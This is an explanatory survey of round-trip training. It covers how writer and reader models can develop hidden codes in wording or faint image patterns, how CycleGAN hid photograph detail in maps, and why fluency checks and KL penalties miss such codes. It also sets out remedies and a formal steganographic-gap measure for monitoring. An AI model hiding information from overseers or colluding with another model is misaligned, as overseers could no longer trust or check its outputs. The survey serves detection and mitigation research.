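# Round-trip training of language models and the incentive to hide information

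## How a round trip can reward a hidden code

Round-trip training teaches machine-learning models to translate, summarise or describe without showing them good examples. One model turns an input into a text. A second model tries to reconstruct the input from that text, and both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The method is attractive mostly because it avoids the cost of writing reference answers, since the reconstruction can be compared with the original input.

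Round-trip translation began as a way to check translations. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Brislin and still use it as a check. They have a model translate English passages into other languages and back, then grade the result against the original. Across the models they compared, the scores correlated closely (rank correlation 0.94) with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

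A test of this kind doesn't change the model, but training on the same score shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever raises that score. Several groups now train this way. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) reward a translation system for how well it preserves an English sentence when translating it into Wolof or Central Aymara and back. In *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding*, the CycleGRPO Team (2026) has a model describe a marked region of an image or a stretch of video and then find it again from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) put a language model's activations (the lists of numbers that make up its internal state) into words and rebuild the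 numbers from the words.

In all of these, people want to read the text in the middle and rely on it. But the score depends on whether the text helps the second model, and a text can help a model in ways that no person would notice.

### The objective

Papers in this area have many names for the same parts. Here the model that produces the text is the writer (elsewhere the encoder, generator, compressor or verbalizer). The model that works back from it is the reader (decoder or reconstructor), and what passes between them is the middle text. A round-trip objective scores the pair on the average error of the whole trip:

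L = E[ d( x, reader(writer(x)) ) ]

In this formula, x is the input and d measures how far the recovered input is from the original. E is the expected value, or average, over inputs and over the texts the writer might produce for each one, since language models pick their words partly at random. The choice of d depends on the material. Attia and Fikri count shared runs of characters and words, the CycleGRPO Team measures how much two regions overlap, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the squared distance between two vectors. The last group also reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always guessing the average vector. The FVE is 0 when the recovered vectors are no better than that guess and 1 when they are perfect.

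The reader and the writer need different training methods to lower the loss. The reader can be trained with gradients, which measure how the error would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly. This usually doesn't work for the writer, because it chooses separate words, and ordinary gradients can't pass through those choices. Researchers therefore train the writer by reinforcement learning. It produces several texts for the same input, the reader's success with each text determines its reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring texts more probable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, samples eight descriptions of each activation and uses the negative squared error as the reward.

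In joint training, both models are trained during the same run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues update both on each batch of data. At every step, they compute the writer's reward by treating the reader as a fixed scorer, and no gradient passes between the models. The models still influence each other over many steps, because the reader learns from the writer's output and the writer is rewarded for whatever the reader has learned to use.

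Most of these systems add a brake. A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) charges the writer for drifting away from a frozen reference model. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) gives the usual form, in which training maximises

J = E[reward] − β · KL(writer ‖ reference)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. At the optimum, the probability of a text is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). So if the reference model assigns two phrasings equal probability and one earns β more reward, that one ends up about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The penalty discourages odd wording but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the text.

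Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective requires the description to be readable, or even to relate in meaning to the activation.

### What a good score measures

The loss requires the middle text to carry information about the input, which can be measured in bits. The entropy of an input is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. For example, eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information between the input and the middle text is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces that entropy.

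Reconstruction and mutual information are tied together by a short inequality, which *High- and Low-level image component decomposition using VAEs for improved reconstruction* (2019) derives for autoencoders, the family of models to which round trips belong:

I(x; z) ≥ H(x) + E[ log₂ q(x | z) ]

Here z is the middle text, H(x) is the entropy of the input, and q(x | z) is the probability the reader assigns to the true input after seeing the text. Squared error, which researchers use for vectors, is the special case in which q is a bell curve of fixed width around the reader's guess. *Infomax Neural Joint Source-Channel Coding via Adversarial Bit Flip* (2020) notes that the inequality becomes an equality when the reader's probabilities are exactly right. Because the data fix H(x), a better reconstruction score raises the lower bound on the information in the text.

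For any tolerated level of error, the code in the middle must carry a minimum number of bits. *Information Potential Auto-Encoders* (2017) sets up the problem this way. If the plain meaning of the middle text carries fewer bits than that, and the reader still reconstructs the original within the tolerated error, the text must carry the remaining bits in some other way.

These formulas have no term for a human reader. Mutual information counts any statistical link between text and input, whether it comes from a stated fact, a choice of synonym, the order of two clauses, or a stray comma.

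### Eight inputs and a choice of wording

Suppose a support desk receives eight kinds of message equally often. Each message is about one of four topics (a refund, a late parcel, a broken item or a wrong address) and comes from either a new or a returning customer. The writer turns each message into a one-line note that may name only the topic. Every topic has two equally good wordings, such as "The customer wants a refund" and "The customer is asking for a refund". The reader sees the note and has to say which of the eight kinds of message it came from.

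Here, an honest writer is one whose wording doesn't depend on the type of customer. The coding writer uses "wants" for new customers and "is asking for" for returning ones.

| | Honest writer | Coding writer |
|---|---|---|
| Note about a new customer | either wording, at random | "wants" |
| Note about a returning customer | either wording, at random | "is asking for" |
| Information about the message | 2 bits | 3 bits |
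| Reader identifies the message | half the time | every time |
| Share of each of the eight possible notes | 1/8 | 1/8 |

With the honest writer, the reader learns the topic but has to guess the customer, so it assigns the true message a probability of one half. The base-2 logarithm of one half is −1, and the inequality above gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits. With the coding writer, the reader assigns the true message a probability of 1, the logarithm is 0, and the text carries all 3 bits. In both columns, the overt meaning (what a competent human reader would take the note to mean) is that somebody wants a refund. The extra bit is carried by a hidden code, which is a regular link between features of the middle text and the input that the reader uses but the overt meaning does not convey.

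The bottom row of the table is the awkward one. Somebody who inspects ten thousand notes without the original messages finds the same eight sentences in the same proportions whichever writer produced them. A fluency score would not separate the two writers either. With the messages to hand, and the idea of tabulating wording against type of customer, the inspector would find the code in a minute. Another way in is a meaning-preserving rewrite, a paraphrase, translation or reordering that keeps the overt meaning. Swapping the two wordings at random cuts the reader's success from every time to half the time under the coding writer and does nothing under the honest one. (Doing this during training, or setting a steep enough KL penalty, would also take away the code's advantage.)

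Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the writer starts out choosing its wording at random and happens to use "wants" for 55% of new customers and 45% of returning ones. A reader trained on these notes learns to answer "new" when it sees "wants" and "returning" otherwise, which is right 55% of the time. A note about a new customer then earns the reward only if it contains "wants". Reinforcement learning strengthens the writer's habit, which makes the cue more reliable and the reader more dependent on it. Chance determines which wording comes to stand for which type of customer in a given run.

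### When a code pays

The toy case needs three conditions, and removing any one of them removes the incentive.

A round trip rewards a hidden code only if the score depends on detail that the overt meaning leaves out. If the desk scored the reader on the topic alone, both writers would score perfectly and the code would earn nothing. The code would also earn nothing extra if the note could say "new customer", because saying so openly would earn the same reward. Designers of round trips are counting on the writer to state such details openly. In CycleGRPO, a vague caption fits several moments in a video and so fails to lead back to the right one, and the reward favours captions that mention whatever sets the moment apart. Round-trip training rewards added information whether it is open or hidden, so a code becomes useful when a rule, a length limit or the nature of the middle text keeps the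 writer from stating the information openly.

A hidden code also needs spare capacity, meaning several equally acceptable ways to word the same overt meaning, which is measured in bits. Each support note has one bit, and a note with only one permitted wording would have none. Ordinary prose has much more. A paragraph with twenty places where either of two synonyms would work equally well has 20 bits, enough to distinguish just over a million inputs. Real synonyms are seldom so evenly matched, so the usable capacity is smaller, but it still grows with the length of the text.

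The reader must also be able to learn the code. If it responds identically to "wants" and "is asking for" and is never updated, training gives the writer no incentive to use one over the other. In joint training, however, the reader learns any regularity that helps. Freezing the reader is only a limited safeguard, because a fixed model can already respond to small differences in wording, and the writer can learn to exploit those responses.

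Even when all three conditions are met and the reward favours a hidden code, a training run may never find one, or may stop before one develops. But it can happen. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that CycleGAN, an image-translation system, hid details of aerial photographs in faint patterns within the maps it generated from them.

### Four outcomes that look alike in the score

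A rising reconstruction score with a disappointing middle text can have several explanations, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is the hidden code just described, where the text reads normally but its wording carries extra information.

Gibberish, unlike a hidden code, is easy to notice. In early experiments without a preliminary round of supervised training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs decay into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They call this steganography, although the older sense of the word is a message concealed inside an innocent-looking one. Gibberish is an extreme form of language drift, the movement of the middle text away from ordinary usage during training, which can also happen without the text looking strange. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the guard against descriptions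 that the reader can exploit and a human cannot understand. That is a fair account of its purpose for garbled text, but a code made of ordinary phrasings stays much closer to the reference model and so incurs a much smaller penalty.

Checks on fluency have the same gap. Attia and Fikri recognised that rewarding the back-translated English might leave the intermediate translation nonsensical, so they scored their translations with a separate language model for each target language. The translations became more probable in five of six languages and very slightly less probable in Bhojpuri. This is decent evidence against gibberish, but it has little bearing on hidden codes, since the coding writer at the support desk would pass the same check.

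The simplest way to make a round trip succeed is to copy the input. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, tried to grade English-to-German translations by translating them back into English and comparing the meaning. Their first version barely agreed with human graders (a correlation of 0.07). One cause they found was that sentences the system had left untranslated came back identical and scored a perfect match. Most of these sentences consisted of names of people, books and places, which are sometimes correctly left in English, so it is not always clear that the system failed. The CycleGRPO Team guards against a version of this problem in video, where a caption could simply state the start and end times. Training penalises timestamps and removes them before the reader sees the caption. Copying means the writer has not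 done the task, but it does not hide information, because anyone can read the copied detail in the middle text.

Finally, the score itself may be wrong. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German translator to score highly on BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation against a human one. The translator learned to produce a clumsy sentence praising a hotel's location and staff, which BLEURT rated highly regardless of the source text. It produced that sentence for 689 of 3,003 test inputs and a nearly identical one for another 386. The BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, fell by 100%.

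The problem persists in better models. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that large language models trained on a similar learned score could end up repeating the source sentence, because the scorer gave that output full marks.

Neither of these two systems was a round trip, and neither had a reader to share a code with. A sentence about a hotel that appears regardless of the input carries no information about that input, unlike a hidden code. A round trip can fail in the same way if a learned scorer compares the recovered input with the original. An exact match or a squared distance is much harder to exploit.

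### A formal definition

The definition of a hidden code given above depends on "what a competent human reader would take the text to say", which is hard to compute. The classical definition of steganography avoids human readers by comparing messages with a collection of texts known to be innocent. A message is well hidden if no statistical test can distinguish it from the collection. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, object that this definition is circular for the reasoning that language models write out, because assembling the collection requires already knowing which texts are innocent. Even a perfect collection would still not expose the support desk's coded notes, because they match the honest ones exactly in their frequencies.

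Their alternative looks at what different agents can do with a message. It starts from a task: some fact Y to guess, some background X, and a utility that scores each guess. For a family V of decoders (rules for turning what an agent sees into an answer), let U(Y | X) be the best average utility that any decoder in V achieves from the background alone, and U(Y | X, Z) the best it achieves with the message Z as well. The usable information in the message is the difference:

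I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Unlike Shannon's measure, which defines the bits used so far, this one depends on the reader. Encryption need not remove any Shannon information from a text, but it can prevent a reader with limited computing power from using that information. Likewise, a message in French has no usable information for decoders that understand only English.

Anwar and colleagues then compare two parties. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know it. The steganographic gap is the difference in what they gain:

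gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

A message is steganographic, for that task and that sentinel, when the gap is positive. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1. For the coding writer at the support desk, with the share of correct answers as the utility and a sentinel that takes notes at face value, the numbers are these:

| Task | Without the note | Receiver | Sentinel | Gap | Normalised gap |
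|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight messages? | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| New or returning customer? | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Which topic? | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same notes are entirely steganographic about the customer but not at all about the topic. Anwar and colleagues defend this dependence on the task by arguing that an auditor is normally looking for a particular kind of harm, not for hidden information in general. However, a gap of zero on one task does not rule out a gap on another.

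The sentinel is harder to choose. The definition takes the best decoder in each family, so if the sentinel could use any rule, its family would include the one that decodes the hidden code, and the gap would vanish. The family must be narrow enough to represent an outsider but capable enough for a fair comparison, and where to draw that line is a judgement. For a round trip, a natural candidate is a language model that is as capable as the reader but has never trained with the writer. The practical requirements are easy to meet, because an auditor can save the middle text and give it to both the reader and the sentinel.

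The gap distinguishes some of the four outcomes but not others. A copied input gives a gap of zero because the sentinel can read the copy too. The hotel sentence also gives zero, because neither the reader nor the sentinel gets any information from it. Gibberish that only the reader can decode gives a positive gap, as a hidden code does. The gap shows that an outsider can't recover the information but doesn't measure whether the text looks normal, so a person or a model still has to read the text to tell a hidden code from gibberish.

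## The image precedent: CycleGAN hid photographs inside maps

The clearest demonstration of a hidden code in a round trip is also one of the oldest, and it involves images. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another, such as horses to zebras or aerial photographs to street maps. Earlier systems mostly learned from matched pairs, but CycleGAN needs only a set of photographs and a set of maps, with no record of which belongs with which.

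### Two generators and two discriminators

CycleGAN consists of four neural networks that train together. One generator, G, turns a photograph into a map, and the other, F, turns a map into a photograph. Each generator has an opponent called a discriminator, a network that sees real and generated images of one kind and learns to tell them apart. A generator's loss falls when its images pass as real. (GAN stands for generative adversarial network, the name for this kind of contest.)

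The contest makes the maps realistic but doesn't make them accurate. G could turn a photograph of a harbour into a flawless map of some suburb, and the discriminator, which never sees the two side by side, could not detect the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a round trip in each direction, by analogy with translating a sentence from English to French and back. For photographs x and maps y, the cycle-consistency loss is

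L_cyc = E[ ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ ] + E[ ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁ ]

where the bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. The full loss adds this term, multiplied by 10, to the two discriminator terms. On the trip that starts from a photograph, G is the writer, F is the reader, and the generated map takes the place of the middle text. On the other trip they swap roles.

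The design assumes that G and F can be exact inverses, with one map for each photograph and one photograph for each map. But a street map leaves out the colour of the roofs and the position of most trees, so many photographs share the same correct map. Given a map with no hidden information, F could at best fill in typical roofs and trees, and every pixel that differed from the original photograph would add to the loss.

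CycleGAN did better than that. Zhu and colleagues noted in passing that its reconstructions were often close to the originals, even on images outside the training set and on aerial photographs and maps, where the photographs vary much more than the maps. They did not investigate the cause.

### Dots on a roof

Chu and colleagues did pursue it, and presented the result at a 2017 workshop that Google's page for the paper lists as "Machine Deception". They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (complete passes through the training data), then tested it on new photographs. One of these showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in their original places in the reconstructed photograph. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result, as did models trained on other datasets.

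Chu and colleagues used a standard image-processing technique to exaggerate contrast within each small neighbourhood of the generated map. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked empty, including the grey patch. A real map treated the same way had no such texture.

A texture might still be a harmless by-product that the reader ignores. To find out, they added random noise z to the map before the reader received it, and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

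V = E[ ‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁ ]

V, averaged over 50 photographs, was already close to its maximum when the noise had an amplitude of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Nobody would notice a change of that size in the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

The effect of the noise depended on its spatial pattern as well as its strength. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel damaged the reconstructed photograph. When neighbouring pixels had similar noise, V dropped quickly to its minimum, even though this smoother noise alters the broad areas of colour that a person reads as the map. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a high-frequency signal (one that changes from pixel to pixel) with very low amplitude.

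V measures only how sensitive the reader is to small changes in the map, and a badly trained reader could be sensitive even without a hidden code. The case for a hidden code is convincing because of three findings together: the reader restores specific details, a person can't find those details in the map, and a disturbance too faint to see stops the reader from restoring them.

Another experiment gives some idea of how the code works. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field in one copy of a photograph, and a second tree into a different part of the field in another copy. They recorded how each edit changed the generated map, then added both changes to the map of the original photograph. From this combined map, the reader produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, so small hidden changes within a single image seem to add up independently. But when the researchers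 added the change for a tree to the map of an unrelated image, the reader sometimes failed to produce a tree.

### An attack with the reader's help

Chu and colleagues explain the code by comparing it with an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny, calculated change to a network's input to force an output of their choosing. They mounted one on the trained reader. They picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map, and then adjusted the map's pixels step by step to minimise

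‖F(y) − x*‖

where y is the adjusted map. For virtually any starting map, a faint added signal was enough to make the reader output the target photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F(G(x)) − x‖, has nearly the same form as the attacker's objective. The attacker searches for one altered map at a time, whereas training adjusts the writer until it produces such maps directly. Because the search succeeds so easily, Chu and colleagues consider it nearly certain that training leads to the same trick.

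In an ordinary attack, the target network stays fixed or its owner tries to harden it. CycleGAN's reader trains on the same loss as the writer, so any change that makes the reader more responsive to the faint signal lowers the loss for both. Chu and colleagues found that the attack needed smaller and smaller changes to the map as training went on, and they attributed this to the reader becoming more sensitive to the signal. The measurement fits that explanation, but a comparison with a reader trained only on maps without hidden signals would have made the argument stronger.

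*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, introduces this case as collusion arising in supervised learning. The word "collusion" fits the effect, though the two networks only follow the gradient of one shared loss.

### Hiding what could have been in plain view

On this account, CycleGAN hides information in the map because a photograph contains more than a map can show. Two later studies found signs of hidden information in cases where that explanation doesn't apply.

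Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another performing the same action against the same background. Each image has one correct counterpart, so the translation need not lose any information. CycleGAN's reconstructions were still more sensitive to faint noise (a score of 6.5) than those of models trained with noise to resist it (1.1). This is indirect evidence of hidden information, since training with noise would make a model less sensitive to it in any case.

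The microscope images in *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) are more persuasive. The round trip starts from the simpler side. The writer receives a mask, a plain drawing of where the cell nuclei should be, and generates a realistic microscope image, from which the reader recovers the mask. The writer could have drawn every nucleus, but in one severe case it drew only one visible nucleus, and the reader still recovered almost the entire mask. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator hardly reacts to missing nuclei, because an image with fewer of them looks just as real.

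As in the support desk example, when the writer can be open, writing in code scores the same as writing openly. Training can then settle on whichever is easier to find.

Utz and colleagues wanted to train software to outline nuclei, using the generated images as inputs and the recovered masks as the correct answers. When an image contains a hidden code, the software trains on a picture of one nucleus labelled as if it contained many.

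### Noise and a second judge

The noise test suggests its own remedy, which is to disturb the map during training so that a faint code never pays. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by changing the loss to

‖F(G(x) + noise) − x‖₁

They also tried a guess discriminator, an extra network that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and predicts which is the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated image of the same scene, and they expected the direct comparison to make traces of hiding easier to detect.

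They devised a test called reconstruction honesty to measure the results. It replaces every pixel in the generated map with the nearest colour from the palette of real maps, which removes faint variation. The score is how much worse the reconstruction becomes, so a reconstruction that relies only on the visible map should score about zero. The second measure, noise sensitivity, adds up the damage to the reconstruction over a range of noise levels. Lower is better on both measures. They tested both remedies on aerial photographs and on frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTA), which CycleGAN translated into maps that colour each object by type.

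| Training | Honesty gap, GTA | Noise sensitivity, GTA | Honesty gap, aerial photographs | Noise sensitivity, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |
| With both | 6.1 | 150.6 | −0.45 | 238.3 |

Every remedy narrowed the honesty gap, and combining them closed it on aerial photographs. But the two measures don't agree well there, since noise sensitivity barely changed. The guess discriminator also missed some hidden information, such as the position of road markings in the game frames.

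Part of the table is hard to interpret because Bashkirova and colleagues used different loss weights in different runs. Plain CycleGAN weighted the reconstruction loss at 10 in both directions. The runs with the guess discriminator alone used weights between 1 and 2, which by itself reduces the incentive to hide a code. A perfect reconstruction made with a hidden code would also fool the guess discriminator, so it isn't obvious how much of the gain comes from adding that discriminator. The cleanest comparison is the noise run on aerial photographs, which kept both weights at 10 and still reduced the gap from 21.8 to 12.3.

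They chose the noise level by eye, picking the lowest one at which details a map should lose, such as road texture, stopped reappearing. For the game frames and aerial photographs, this was a standard deviation of 0.06, or seven to eight brightness levels.

Less hiding improved translation only slightly. On the game frames, adding noise raised the accuracy of the generated maps from 22.6% to 24.0%, while a system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. Plain CycleGAN could mislabel an object and still reconstruct it. In one frame, it labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly.

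### Filters, and transformations that leave the code intact

Another approach cleans the image as it passes from one generator to the other. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) did this with a denoiser, a network that removes faint speckle from pictures. They turned daytime scenes into night-time ones as training data for software that labels the parts of a scene. This data worked better than data from standard CycleGAN and two other translation systems.

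Utz and colleagues later compared this denoiser with two alternatives, adding noise and applying their own filter, which removes the highest 50% of an image's frequencies. They trained the nucleus-outlining software on images generated with each method, then tested it on real microscope images. They measured its performance with F1 scores, which combine missed nuclei and false detections, with 100 as perfect. On the more varied of their two datasets, under the stricter of two matching rules, the average scores were 43.3 for plain CycleGAN, 44.5 with noise, 62.4 with the denoiser and 67.4 with the filter.

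The denoiser reduced the hiding but didn't eliminate it, and some nuclei missing from the image still turned up in the recovered mask. Noise appeared to eliminate it, but made training so unstable that results varied enormously between runs. The filter is well suited to removing a code that occupies high frequencies, but none of these experiments tests whether longer training would move the code to frequencies that the filter lets through.

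Disturbing the image does not always stop a model from hiding information in it. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied systems that change one feature of a face, for example by adding glasses, and are trained by undoing the change. The existing system StarGAN lost wrinkles and moles when it added glasses, but restored nearly all of them when it removed the glasses. Gao and colleagues tried to disrupt the hidden information by transforming the edited face before the system reversed the edit. Horizontal flips, random colour changes and affine changes (rotating, shifting and resizing the image) did not stop the model from hiding detail, and the edited faces still visibly lacked it.

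The likely reason is that these transformations move or rescale the hidden pattern without erasing it. A flipped face contains a flipped code, and the training target was flipped to match, so the network decoding the face could still use the code. Noise differs because it destroys information. Gao and colleagues judged that noise did reduce the hiding but lowered image quality. The noise run scored 6.06 on FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better), against 5.15 to 5.49 for the other transformations. Their judgement that noise reduced the hiding seems to rest on looking at the faces, since their numerical measure of hidden detail was worst in the noise run.

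### Giving the detail somewhere to go

The remaining remedies reduce the need to hide information. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's red, green and blue, where the network that makes the map could store what the map had no room for. Gao and colleagues' own solution is somewhat similar. They feed the original face's fine detail directly into the last stages of the generator, and add a discriminator that checks the output's fine detail. The wrinkles then appear in the edited face, and the FID falls to 4.04.

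*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses the hidden signal to try to prevent a different error. If the real maps in training have place names printed on them, a generator that turns photographs into maps learns to invent names, because the discriminator can more easily tell maps without names from real ones. When CycleGAN turns a map into a photograph and back, the names have no visible counterpart in the photograph, so it hides them there. The hidden signal therefore marks exactly the parts of the map that have no equivalent in the photograph.

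StegoGAN makes this signal explicit. An added network, partway through the generator that makes photographs, marks the map features that have no counterpart in photographs. The system removes these features from the photograph and passes them separately to the generator that turns the photograph back into a map. It also adds noise with an amplitude of 0.01 to the photograph, which blocks the hidden signal. The map generator can also use the removed features during training, so its maps can pass the discriminator without made-up names. In a test that converted one type of brain scan into another, using only scans of healthy brains, CycleGAN added false tumours to 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN.

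A network with an open side channel needs a penalty for overusing it. StegoGAN penalizes marking too much as unmatched, and when Wu and colleagues removed this penalty, the FID of the generated maps rose from 77 to 271. Without it, the network could send everything through the side channel and had little reason to translate. Setting the penalty takes judgement, because any two sets of images have features that don't match when compared in enough detail.

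### From pixels to words

The incentive carries over to text, since a summary leaves out most of a document as a map leaves out most of a photograph, but text has much less room for hiding information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values. If each could take either of two neighbouring levels without visible effect, the image could hide 196,608 bits, nearly ten thousand times as much as a paragraph with twenty free choices between two synonyms. Text also has no equivalent of a shift by one brightness level, because a person can see that a word has changed even if they attach no importance to it.

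Learning a code should also be harder in text. In CycleGAN, the gradient passes from the reader through the pixels into the writer, so every update indicates how to change each pixel value. A writer trained by reinforcement learning gets no such gradient, so it has to produce a useful pattern by chance before training can reinforce it.

The opportunity to hide information depends heavily on what the first network passes to the second, as a case halfway between pictures and words shows. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, trained one network to label every pixel of a street scene as road, traffic sign and so on, and a second to rebuild the scene from the labels. Labels are as discrete as words, but the first network passed on its raw numerical scores for every possible label, and faint watermarks of the scene appeared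 in those scores. Rounding the scores or adding noise to them raised labelling accuracy (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) by up to 5.7 percentage points. Without that step, the round trip had left the labelling slightly worse than ordinary training did. Passing on only the highest-scoring label for each pixel would have prevented this kind of hiding altogether. A language model that sends actual words also prevents it, but some summarisers pass on word probabilities during training, which makes it possible again.

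A code hidden in text is more durable than the one CycleGAN hid in its maps. CycleGAN's signal was so faint that saving the file could destroy it, whereas a choice between "wants" and "is asking for" survives saving, copying and printing, and is removed only by rewording the sentence.

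## Back-translation and paraphrase reconstruction when the writer is not rewarded

A writer model won't develop a code made of word choices unless something in training produces it. The standard round trip in machine translation doesn't, because it trains only the reader on the result.

### Training only the reader

Neural translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations, which are scarce, while text in a single language is plentiful. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, put the plentiful kind to use through back-translation, an idea from older statistical systems. To build an English-to-German translator, they took four steps:

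1. Train a German-to-English translator on 4.2 million human-translated pairs.
2. Use it to translate 3.6 million German news sentences into English.
3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with the German sentence it came from.
4. Train the English-to-German translator on a mixture of these synthetic pairs and the human ones.

The round trip starts with a German sentence. A German-to-English system, the writer, translates it into English, which is the middle text. The reader is the English-to-German system that people will eventually use. Back-translation raised the reader's BLEU score on a 2015 test set from 22.8 to 25.7. Replacing the English with a dummy word gave only 23.2, so most of the gain depended on the middle text's content.

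The reader's loss on the synthetic pairs is a true round-trip loss, since it measures how well the reader recovers the German. But the writer finished its work before the reader's training began. The gradient of the loss shows what this leaves out. If the writer w produces a middle text z for an input x, and the reader r assigns the true input a probability r(x | z), then

∇L = −E[ ∇ log r(x | z) ] − E[ log r(x | z) · ∇ log w(z | x) ]

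The term containing ∇ log r improves the reader on whatever texts it receives. The term containing ∇ log w changes the writer, shifting probability toward texts from which the reader recovers the input better. Back-translation drops the second term.

At the support desk, the reader would still learn to use a frozen writer's slight preference for writing "wants" when the customer is new. But that preference would never get stronger, because the writer receives no reward.

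The reader's success can still affect the writer if people choose the writer whose reader performs best. Sennrich and colleagues compared three reverse set-ups, which scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU at German-to-English translation. The English-to-German systems trained on their output scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6. Picking the best of three conveys at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) about what suits the reader. This choice could favour a writer that already happened to have a code, but it couldn't build one word by word.

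Leaving out the reward doesn't seem to lower translation quality much. In 2026, Attia and Fikri still described back-translation as the dominant way to use single-language text for languages with little parallel data. They compared it with their own round-trip reinforcement learning on chrF++, a score based on shared runs of characters and words. With a smaller model, back-translation averaged 36.18 and their method 36.49. With a larger one, the averages were 38.38 and 38.18. The comparison isn't quite even, because back-translation needs text in the low-resource language and their method needs only English.

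### Two translators that take turns

In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a translation system without any human translations. The system starts from a word-for-word dictionary, which it infers from separate collections of text in the two languages. It translates the English collection into bad French and the French collection into bad English, then trains to recover each original sentence from its bad translation. The improved system translates both collections again, and the cycle repeats. On image captions, English-to-French translation scored 8.54 BLEU with word-for-word translation and 32.76 after three rounds of training. The same model trained on human translations scored 56.83.

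Each translation direction is the writer on one trip and the reader on the other. Lample and colleagues freeze one direction while training the other. They contrast this with dual learning, an earlier method that rewards the writer through the reader using reinforcement learning, which they call notoriously inefficient. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, kept the arrangement in a simpler system. They write that they "do not back-prop through the reverse model which generated the data", partly for simplicity and partly because doing so had not improved results. None of these reasons concerns hidden codes, so any protection the design gives against them is a side effect.

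The writer is also not completely frozen, because both neural systems use mostly the same parameters in both directions, and an update that improves the reader changes the writer too. That update still comes only from the ∇ log r term, so it does not reward a translation for helping the reader reconstruct the original. The 2017 system also used round-trip BLEU to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, which again selects among writers that have already been trained.

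Both systems also practise reconstructing sentences within one language, and they add noise to the input to keep the model from simply copying each word. This has little to do with preventing codes. Without noise, the model quickly learns to copy, which would work equally well on random words. Lample and colleagues therefore drop each word with a probability of 0.1 and shuffle the rest so that no word moves more than about three places. In the 2017 system, removing the noise cut English-to-French BLEU after one round from 27.48 to 16.76. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) describes another failure that this practice prevents, in which an untrained writer produces meaningless sentences and the reader learns to ignore them and generate plausible text.

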